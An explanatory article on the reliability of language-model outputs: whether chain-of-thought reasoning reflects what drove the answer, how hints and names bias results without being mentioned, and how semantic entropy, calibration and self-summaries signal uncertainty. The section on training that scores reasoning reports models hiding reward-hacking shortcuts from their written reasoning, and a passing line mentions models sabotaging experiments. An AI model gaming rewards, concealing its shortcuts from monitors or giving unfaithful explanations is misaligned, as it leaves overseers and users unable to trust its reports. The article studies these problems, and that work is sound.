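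The researchers' explanation is that a handwritten sentence often doesn't fit the surrounding text, so the model continues as if it weren't there or soon reverses it. The results from the blackmail scenario partly support this, since 24.5 per cent of handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 11.4 per cent of the model's own. But the plan changed nearly as often with handwritten sentences (64.7 per cent) as with the model's own (67.4 per cent), so many of those changes must have faded before the final action. A small effect from a handwritten sentence is therefore weak evidence that the idea in it has little influence on the model.

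### Influences the reasoning leaves out

Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated explanation matches what influenced the output. Researchers often test it by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Macar and colleagues studied how a hint affects the answer when the reasoning doesn't mention it. They had DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

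Macar and colleagues then removed the hint from the prompt, pasted in the opening part of that reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with longer and longer parts. As they pasted in more of the reasoning, the model gave the hinted answer more often, and the rise was usually gradual, with no sudden jump at one sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. Across all the texts, the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, was 30 per cent less common when there was a hint.

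Reasoning that ends in B will tend to lead other runs to B whether or not a hint produced it, so the rise alone doesn't show what the hint did. The gradual shape of the rise is more informative, because it means the bias is spread over many sentences that each look reasonable. A reader who looks for one false statement may not find one.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the largest of these tests, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and a language model judged that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of them. Across models, the rate ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the hints, it was lowest, at 35.5 per cent, for the one that told the model it had chosen the wrong answer in an earlier conversation.

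The rates at which models mention hints depend heavily on the test. Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39 per cent for that model and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the models more likely to mention them. A second method of judging the same cases raised Young's overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent.

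Random variation also affects these figures. Young ran each question once without a hint and once with each hint, at temperature zero, and attributed any switch to the hinted answer to the hint. But answers can change between runs even at temperature zero, and reasoning that leaves out a hint is not unfaithful if the hint had no effect. One of the six hints only moved the target answer to the top of the list, and the 186 switches that followed it give a rough idea of how many were coincidences. If every kind of hint had about that many coincidental switches, they would make up 29 per cent of the 650 cases involving an earlier conversation, but only 9 per cent of the 2,034 involving an expert's opinion. Repeating each question many times, as Macar and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem.

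Users who see only the final answer learn much less than those who also see the reasoning. Words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young counted these words with a list of keywords, so the figures are approximate, but the gap appeared in all 12 models.

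Reasoning can also mention a hint and still have no effect on the answer. Du and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to judge who was in the wrong in 100 everyday disputes. At least one step clearly changed the odds of the verdict in 58 per cent of the reasoning texts written without a hint, but in only 15 per cent of those written with one. When given a hint, the model followed it 95 per cent of the time. In most of these cases, the hint seems to have settled the verdict before the reasoning began.

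### A decision about a job applicant

Macar and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They changed the name on each résumé to suggest a man or a woman, Black or white, and kept the rest the same. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, with an average of 46 per cent "yes".

For each combination of résumé and name, the researchers generated 500 reasoning texts and restarted each text once from every sentence. One restart reveals little about a single sentence, so they grouped sentences with similar meanings and averaged within each group C:

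effect(C) = average of [ p(yes | text up to and including the sentence) − p(yes | text before the sentence) ]

A positive number means that sentences of this kind made an interview more likely. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified made an interview less likely, and remarks about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking both English and Spanish, often did too. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a "no" 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. Ranking sentences by how often they precede a rejection would have put it near the top.

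Models almost never mention ethnicity or gender in their written reasoning about job candidates. But they wrote sentences favouring an interview somewhat more often when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a white man (a correlation of 0.25). A separate statistical analysis found that differences in which sentences the models wrote could account for an average of 77.5 per cent of the name's effect, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés.

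A rejected applicant who read that they were overqualified would learn something true, because such remarks did lower the chance of an interview. But they could not tell from the text whether the model would have made the same remark about the résumé under another name. To find out, someone has to run the same résumé many times under different names.

### Explanations on request

A user can also ask a chatbot to explain an answer it has already given. The explanation is new text, which the model samples based on the conversation so far, just as it sampled the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, considers it unlikely that they reflect genuine introspection. It also points out that identical inputs can lead to different answers and different explanations, so a single run isn't enough to determine whether an explanation is faithful.

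Some explanations make a claim that anyone can test. For example, the chatbot might tell the user that it would have said "yes" if the commute had been 20 minutes. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) calls such a claim faithful if the change does flip the model's answer, and also measures how small the change is. The size of the change matters because a claim like "I would have said yes if the salary were ten million dollars" is probably correct but doesn't help the user understand the "no".

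*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models have trouble proposing changes that are both small and sufficient to flip their answer. By default, they propose changes so large that the answer is bound to flip, and when they propose small changes, the answer often stays the same. The models did not try to predict their own answers before claiming that a change would flip them, and instructing them to do so did not significantly help.

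*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different test and reaches a more favourable conclusion. An observer sees a model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a similar question. If the explanation improves the predictions, it contains real information about the model, and the paper reports that self-explanations do help. The two results are compatible because an explanation such as "The commute was too long" can help someone predict that a shorter commute makes "yes" more likely, even if the model can't tell how short it would have to be.

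When answers are sampled, both tests need many runs, because a single rerun can change the answer by chance. An observer who knew the exact odds of a 70/30 answer could still predict it correctly only 70 per cent of the time, so poor predictions don't always mean the explanation is poor.

### When training hides the shortcuts

Training can cause a model to leave more out of its written reasoning. Developers often train models by rewarding outputs that pass an automatic test, and models can learn shortcuts that pass the test without doing the task properly. Researchers call this reward hacking. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any released model, to estimate what happens when training scores a model's written reasoning as well as its solutions.

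*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results showing that, over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, then every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, became 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it was improving.

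In a similar run that did not score the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that scoring the reasoning caused the fall, although the runs were small.

### What users can get from the reasoning

Written reasoning is still useful because the user can check it as an argument, whatever caused the answer. In the physics problem described earlier, GPT-3.5's equation came to 8.9 but its answer was 9.8, and a user who read the working could have caught the mistake without knowing anything about the model. Reasoning also sometimes reveals an influence that the answer leaves out, as in most of Young's cases. A mention of the professor's opinion is good reason to suspect that it affected the answer, but the absence of a mention is only weak evidence that it had no effect.

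Written reasoning is probably most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out the steps, as Macar and colleagues argue. Du and colleagues found that harder mathematics problems more often had at least one step that changed the odds. Researchers still tend not to rely on the text alone. In a 2026 study of models that sabotage experiments, Anthropic researchers treat written reasoning cautiously and compare it with what the model did in similar runs. Newer designs may also write out less of their reasoning. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the usual sequence of steps.

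Resampling would give users better information, but it takes a lot of computation. A typical solution in *Thought Anchors* had 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Restarting it 100 times from every sentence takes 14,400 runs of about 2,100 tokens each, or 30 million tokens, roughly 7,000 times the length of the solution. Testing a single sentence halfway through, with 100 runs starting just before it and 100 just after, still takes about 100 times the solution's length. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a method that avoids resampling because of this computation, and Macar and colleagues suggest restarting only from the most promising points. For now, they consider their approach better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring.

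The user also needs to be able to restart the model in the middle of its reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but a chat window normally offers only a new run from the prompt. Ordinary users would therefore need the provider, or an organisation that uses the model for decisions such as hiring, to resample and report the result in plain terms. For the job offer, the report might say that 60 of 100 runs ended in "no" with the remark about the commute, compared with 20 of 100 without it.

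Without such a report, a user can still run the whole prompt several times in new chats and compare the reasons as well as the answers. If the commute appears as often in the runs that end in "yes" as in those that end in "no", it probably doesn't explain why the answers differ.

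## What agreement between answers says about truth

If a chatbot gives the same answer in ten separate runs, that answer is usually more likely to be right than one it gives in only some of them. Researchers use this to detect errors automatically. But a model can be wrong in the same way every time, and varying answers are not always a sign of error.

### Four reasons why answers vary

Some questions have many good answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) gives the example of asking for an animal that lives in the desert. A chatbot might name a camel in one run and a scorpion in another, and both would be right.

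Other questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives the example "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia", depending on what the user meant.

The model may also lack the knowledge to answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describe a model that sometimes correctly says that the drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C and sometimes wrongly says that it targets KRAS G12D. They call an answer a confabulation if it is wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed.

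Finally, rounding differences can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, as happened with Feynman's birthplace. The probabilities are usually that close for another reason, such as two equally good wordings or a gap in the model's knowledge.

Only one of these reasons, a lack of knowledge, is a direct sign that the answer may be false. If the question was ambiguous, the user can ask it again more precisely. If there are several good answers, the variety is harmless to a user who needs only one. A close call is also harmless if it changes only the wording, but if it changes the conclusion, users should be as suspicious as they would be of any other change of conclusion.

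Researchers call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from a lack of knowledge. Aleatoric uncertainty, as *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) explains, comes from the task itself. It includes cases where the question is ambiguous and cases where it has many good answers.

### Three signals of uncertainty

The cheapest signal, token probability, needs only one run. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Long answers always get tiny products, so researchers often average the logarithms instead:

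score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token i | prompt and earlier tokens)

where N is the number of tokens. For the three tokens, this average corresponds to a typical probability of 0.71 per token. The weakness of this signal is that it measures the wording as well as the claim. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" divide the probability of a single answer among them, so each can look unlikely even if the model almost never names another city.

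Majority agreement is the share of runs that give the most common answer. It suits multiple-choice questions and sums, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match.

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, extends this idea to answers in free text:

1. Run the question several times. They used ten runs.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model can judge.
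3. Calculate how widely the answers spread across the groups.

The measure of spread is

H = −Σ p(c) × log p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. (Another version weights the answers by their token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly.) With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, the entropy is

−(0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.2 + 0.1 × log 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

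Ten identical answers form one group with a share of 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the entropy is zero, even if all ten answers are wrong.

| Split of ten answers | Majority agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| All different | 10% | 2.30 |

Entropy differs across the three splits with 70 per cent agreement because it also depends on how the minority answers are spread. But it relies on the answers being grouped well. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The software put these in different groups and raised a false alarm.

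### How well the signals find errors

Researchers usually grade such signals by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect signal scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

In tests by Farquhar and colleagues across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.79 at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, while entropy based on wording alone averaged 0.69. A score of 0.79 means that when a right answer is paired with a wrong one, the wrong one still looks more certain about one time in five.

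Later results vary with the model and the questions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports semantic entropy scores on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, from 0.75 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.88 for Llama 3.2 3B. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), scores for three models were between 0.79 and 0.85 on TriviaQA but between 0.61 and 0.71 on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.60 for semantic entropy alone on its own benchmark, and 0.82 for a detector that combines it with 30 other features.

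Counting the words that answers share is simpler than computing semantic entropy and may sometimes be enough. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (Mittal and Mittal, 2026) tested both methods on two small models compressed to run on phones and laptops. Counting shared words scored 0.84 on one model and 0.87 on the other, while semantic entropy scored 0.69 and 0.89. The paper concludes that the ranking of detectors reverses from one model to the other. But the models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

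Phillips and colleagues tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and they caution that much larger ones may fail differently.

### Turning agreement into a probability

AUROC measures only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. It doesn't show whether an answer that appears in seven runs out of ten has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a system is calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right.

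A common measure is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its actual accuracy, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Average confidence | Answers | Actually right | Gap | Share of answers × gap |
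|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 15 points | 7.5 |
| 75% | 30 | 21 (70%) | 5 points | 1.5 |
| 50% | 20 | 9 (45%) | 5 points | 1.0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | | **10.0** |

The expected calibration error is 10 percentage points, or 0.10. Every bin here is overconfident, but the formula uses only the size of each gap, not its direction, so an equally underconfident system would have the same error.

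Good calibration doesn't guarantee that a signal can pick out errors. A system that is right 70 per cent of the time and attaches "70 per cent" to every answer has a calibration error of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, halving every confidence score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged. To turn agreement into a usable probability, someone has to compare it with accuracy on many questions with known answers.

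### Wrong in every run

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that a model repeats. The researchers took a model's wrong answer to a question, generated 15 more answers, and called the error self-consistent if they all meant the same thing. On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. On errors that varied between runs, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92.

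The low scores follow largely from the definition, since the researchers selected errors that showed no spread between answers. The results for other signals are more informative. Token probability also did much worse on self-consistent errors (0.46 to 0.63) than on the others (0.65 to 0.86), so the models assigned high probabilities to many of these errors too.

An invented example shows how much protection agreement gives. A model answers 1,000 questions ten times each, and its first answer is right for 900 of them:

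| Ten runs | First answer right | First answer wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 810 | 30 | 3.6% |
| Some differ | 90 | 70 | 44% |

When all runs agree, the risk of error falls from 10 per cent to 3.6 per cent, but further runs would not reveal the 30 consistent errors. Suppose a better model eliminates 60 of the 70 varying errors and none of the consistent ones. Disagreement would then expose only 10 of the 40 remaining errors. Tan and colleagues found a similar trend in the Qwen and Llama models of 2024. On science questions, larger models made far fewer varying errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

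Consistent errors also limit systems that refuse to answer when they are uncertain. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, Phillips and colleagues found that no entropy threshold brought the error rate below 15 per cent unless the system refused almost every question. Adding a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right, lowered this minimum error rate.

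Newer commercial models also perform consistently but repeat errors. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 on 993 practice questions for a certificate in Scrum, a method of organising software teams. Each model answered every question five times with each of three prompts. The models got roughly 90 to 97 per cent right, and no model's score with a given prompt varied by more than 1.6 percentage points between runs.

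A model's total score can stay about the same between runs while its individual answers change, as happened with Llama-3-8B in the test by Pinhanez and colleagues. Few answers can change this way when scores are very high, because two runs that each get 97 per cent right can differ on at most 6 per cent of the questions.

All three models wrongly agreed that one team member, the Product Owner, is the main person responsible for engaging stakeholders, a job the official guide gives to the whole team. Vilar and colleagues suggest that the models follow a view that is common in the industry and online. On another question, all the models chose an answer that the answer key did not accept, but this was not clearly an error, because the guide also supports that answer.

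Asking a different model is often a better check than asking the same one again. Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. This check is limited, as the Scrum questions show, because models that learned from similar text are likely to share popular misconceptions.

### When the question causes the variation

*Why Don't You Know?* tested how the signals respond to different reasons for variation. Each of its 539 question sets has one question with a single right answer, one with several, and one that lacks a crucial detail, for which the right response is to ask for clarification. The paper tested 16 signals on five models, including GPT-4.1, and scored how well each signal ranked right responses above wrong ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

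Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with a single answer. The score fell to 0.43 on questions with several good answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War", and to 0.44 on a mixture of clear questions and ones with a missing detail. All 16 signals got worse in both cases. The models looked too uncertain when a question had several good answers. They looked too certain when a detail was missing, presumably because they often kept to one reading of the question.

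Staliūnaitė and colleagues found that on ambiguous questions, error rates were similar whether semantic entropy was low or high. Entropy also did little better than chance at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Llama 3.1-8B. The detector predicted errors better when the researchers also told it how ambiguous each question was.

A user can often learn more from reading the different answers than from any score. "Anagram" and "dyslexia" are answers to different questions, and a camel and a scorpion can both live in the desert. But sotorasib's target can't be both G12C and G12D, so at least one of those answers is wrong.

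### Errors in long answers

A long answer makes many claims, and another run may cover different ones, so comparing whole texts reveals little. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split biographies by GPT-4 into single claims and, for each claim, had a language model write questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three times, and the researchers calculated the entropy across these answers and the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

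False claims often come in a row, and the later ones are harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied long answers from four Qwen3 models. Semantic entropy was 28 to 34 per cent lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on those that began a series. The follow-on errors were also nearly four times as numerous as the initial ones.

Chakrabarti attributes this to each token becoming part of the text that the model continues. If a biography names the wrong university, the model may place the person's teachers and early work there in nearly every continuation. Variation between runs might reveal the first mistake, but the later ones look certain because they are consistent with the first. Asking about each claim in a new chat may help, since the false statement is no longer in the prompt.

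### Reasoning models and the cost of more runs

Majority agreement among a few runs is a fairly weak signal for reasoning models. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models on 17 sets of questions. The table gives the AUROC of agreement alone, and of agreement combined with the confidence that the model states in words:

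| Subject | 2 runs | 5 runs | 8 runs | 2 runs with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Science and engineering | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Humanities and other subjects | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

Two runs can only agree or disagree, which partly explains the low scores in the first column. Long reasoning may also make agreement a weaker signal. For one model, gpt-oss-20b, agreement was less informative at high reasoning effort than at low effort when both used the same number of tokens. Perhaps a long chain of thought already rules out several answers, which leaves less uncertainty for further runs to reveal.

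Ten runs take about ten times the computation of one. Semantic entropy also requires comparing the answers' meanings, which takes 90 comparisons if all ten answers differ and every pair is checked in both directions. Each extra run takes especially large amounts of computation with reasoning models because it includes a full chain of thought. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per run. They recommend combining two runs with the model's stated confidence, which did better in every subject group than agreement alone across eight runs.

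Some methods avoid most of the extra runs. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes probes that estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal activity in a single pass. In *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*, such probes scored 0.74 to 0.78 on TriviaQA, lower than semantic entropy itself for all three models. *Learning When to Sample* (2026) uses signals from one chain of thought to decide whether more are needed.

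### Comparison with an expert model

In November 2026, a group of researchers proposed a score that compares a model with a stronger one instead of with itself. Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, call the model under test the student and the stronger model the expert. Their method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, collect the expert's answers to many questions. A student's token counts as a match if the expert's answer has the same token at that position.
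2. For each common token, learn which patterns of internal activity in the student tend to accompany a match. The resulting program is called a calibrator.
3. When the student answers a new question, use the calibrator to estimate, for each token, how strongly the student's internal activity supports accepting it as a match.
4. Combine these estimates with ordinary measures of token probability and entropy into 15 numbers that summarise the whole answer. A classifier trained on answers already marked right or wrong then predicts whether the new answer is correct.

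After the preparation, the method no longer needs the expert, and the student answers only once. Comparing repeated answers can't reveal an error that the student makes every time, but the student's internal activity might still resemble cases where its answer differed from the expert's. The method could therefore catch some consistent errors, although the main results don't report these separately.

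Ermilova and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers the classifier accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. Guessing scores 0.5. On medical questions answered by four small models, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 using all 15 numbers. The best conventional measure for each model scored 0.02 to 0.07 lower for three models and about 0.10 lower for Qwen3-8B. Some of this gain may come from using 15 numbers instead of one, and the researchers acknowledge that the calibrator's estimates help only when combined with the conventional measures.

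The results for mathematics were weaker. When Ermilova and colleagues trained the classifier on one batch of problems and tested it on another, its scores using the 15 numbers were 0.52 and 0.50 under two ways of marking the answers. They attribute the low scores to a difference between the batches in the share of correct answers. Such differences are likely in real use, where nobody knows that share in advance.

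The method also requires access to the student's internal activity and a new calibrator for each model and subject, so an ordinary user can't apply it to a commercial chatbot. Even a provider would be measuring how closely an answer resembles the expert's rather than whether it is true. A correct answer worded differently from the expert's can have many mismatched tokens, and if the expert shares a popular misconception, the calibrator will learn to accept it.

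## Whether a model can describe its own range of answers

Few users will run a prompt ten times to see how much the answers vary. If the model could describe the other answers it might have given, they could ask once instead.

Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026), in *SelfReflect*, tested whether models can do this. In their example, a user asks for the main city of France. The model answers Paris in most runs, but Marseille or Toulouse in a few. It could convey this in three ways:

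| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| A number | Paris, 75 per cent sure |
| A hedge in words | Very probably Paris |
| A summary of the range | Probably Paris (75 per cent), but possibly Toulouse or Marseille |

The number and the hedge describe confidence in a single answer. Only the summary lists the alternatives, so users need it to know what else to check.

### A test for summaries

Kirchhof and colleagues call a summary ideal if it carries the same information about the model's next answer as a large sample of its answers does. If A₁ to A_N are the sampled answers, S is the summary and B is one more answer from the same model, then

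p(B | S) = p(B | A₁, …, A_N)

A summary that mentions only Paris fails because a reader would not expect the model to answer Marseille. A summary also fails if it includes Orléans, which the model never gives, or makes Toulouse sound as likely as Paris.

Nobody can calculate these probabilities for every possible text. But the researchers prove that, under mild conditions, the equation holds exactly when the summary and the samples lead to the same predictions for any word missing from B. They therefore use a fill-in-the-blank test:

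1. Sample 50 answers to a question, such as who was the first Australian prime minister, and obtain the summary to be tested.
2. Sample another answer and blank out one word, such as the surname after "Edmund".
3. Show the question, the summary and the incomplete answer to a second language model, the judge, and record the probability it gives each word. In the paper's illustration, "Barton" gets 70 per cent and "Deakin" 28.
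4. Replace the summary with the 50 answers and do the same. "Barton" now gets 78 per cent and "Deakin" 18.
5. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities.

They repeat this for every word, except very common ones, in 50 further answers to each question and average the distances. A lower score means a better summary.

The check of the test used 1,000 questions from each of three collections. For these, another model wrote good summaries and almost good ones, which were accurate but left out some possibilities and details. The test scored the good summary higher in 93.2 per cent of pairs. A language model asked to rate the summaries did so in 47.3 per cent, no better than chance. However, the test doesn't penalise length, so pasting all 50 answers together would probably score very well.

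### What models list when asked

Kirchhof and colleagues then tested 20 open models from 2024 and 2025. They compared three outputs: a plain answer, a summary that the model wrote after reasoning about the possibilities, and a summary that it wrote after the researchers had sampled 20 of its answers and put them in the prompt. These are some of the scores, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model | Plain answer | Summary after reasoning | Summary of 20 samples |
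|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 120 | 96 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning model) | 96 | 105 | 90 |
| Qwen3 32B (reasoning model) | 93 | 96 | 85 |

Asking a model directly for a summary of its possible answers usually scored worse than the plain answer, and never scored more than two points better. Summarising 20 sampled answers scored better than the plain answer for every model except the smallest.

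The plain answer is hard to beat because it is the best possible summary whenever a model always answers the same way, as Qwen2.5 72B did on half the questions. Listing alternatives then worsens the model's score, but Qwen2.5 72B often did so. Its summaries offered several options two-thirds of the time when its samples agreed and 85 per cent of the time when they disagreed, so users could learn little from its hedging about whether its answers varied.

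The options listed in the model's summaries were also often missing from its sampled answers. When asked when the Colombian municipality of Valdivia was founded, the model gave ten different dates in ten samples, from 1616 to 1886. Its summary suggested two dates in 1679, neither of which was among the ten.

Sampling and then summarising took 4.5 seconds per question, compared with 1.6 seconds for a plain answer. A user can do the same by hand by asking the question in several new chats, pasting the answers into another, and asking for a summary that includes how often each one came up. The summary may still miss rare answers. An answer that appears in 5 per cent of runs has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in any of 20 runs.

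### Faithful summaries of wrong answers

A summary can accurately describe a model's range of answers even if most of those answers are false. Qwen2.5 72B was asked which company announced in 2002 that it would move production from Malmesbury, in England, to Malaysia. The summary of 50 samples put Smiths Aerospace first and listed Dyson, the correct answer, among the alternatives. If the model had answered only "Dyson", it would have been right but would have misrepresented its range.

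Kirchhof and colleagues intend their score to measure only how well a summary matches the model's range of answers. They also found that summaries of samples contained the right answer 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.3 per cent for plain answers. But a list of several answers has more chances to include the right one, and the user still has to work out which it is.

A model's stated confidence can match how often its answers are correct, which is called calibration, or how often it gives the same answer. If a model answers "Smiths Aerospace" in 60 per cent of runs and states 60 per cent confidence, that figure accurately describes its behaviour. But if answers given with 60 per cent confidence are right only 20 per cent of the time, the model is badly calibrated.

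### Stated confidence and accuracy

Recent models tend to overstate their confidence, but the confidence they state is usually still somewhat informative. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence on average and was right about 82 per cent of the time. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, and became mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), all eight models were overconfident on one set of questions, by 10 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by almost 60 points for the worst model.

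Some models overrate themselves and others underrate themselves, so users can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents predict their scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, while Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and graded their stated confidence with the Brier score:

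Brier score = average of (p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25 per cent scores 0.1875 on average, and lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the guesser, although some of them had reasonable accuracy. The Brier score also rewards being right, so it is not a pure measure of calibration.

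Overconfidence can also be severe on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50 per cent chance of settling. They removed those that were unclear or already solved, then had it attempt the remaining 87. Its stated chances averaged 62 per cent, but it solved only nine, or 10 per cent. Selection probably explains part of this gap, because a list of problems that the model rates highly will contain many that it overrates.

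The stated chances were still useful for choosing what to work on. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75 per cent or more, but only 5 of the other 70. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were only nine successes.

### Stated confidence and the model's own samples

To compare hedges with a model's own behaviour, researchers put both on a scale from 0 to 1. *MetaFaith* (2025) splits a response into N claims and calculates

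faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|

Decisiveness is how certain a claim's wording sounds to a reader. Confidence here means the model's consistency, which *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines as the share of sampled responses that don't contradict the claim.

Suppose a model writes that Barack Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961. The first claim sounds certain and no sampled answer contradicts it, so the gap between expressed certainty and consistency is 0. If "possibly" conveys 50 per cent certainty but 90 per cent of samples are consistent with 1961, the gap for the second claim is 0.4. The average gap is 0.2, so the response scores 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

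A model that is nearly always consistent could score well by never hedging. Researchers therefore group claims by how consistently the model makes them, average the scores within each group, then average the group scores with equal weight. A model that always sounds certain scores only about 0.5 this way. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, so their hedges add only a little information about how their answers would vary.

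### What information a model has about its other answers

According to one argument, a model cannot report its range of answers because it has no access to answers it didn't generate. Other runs leave no trace in the current one, whose text records only the chosen tokens. If the user asks what else the model might have answered, the reply is a fresh sample, and the alternatives in it may not be ones the original prompt would have produced. The Valdivia dates fit this account.

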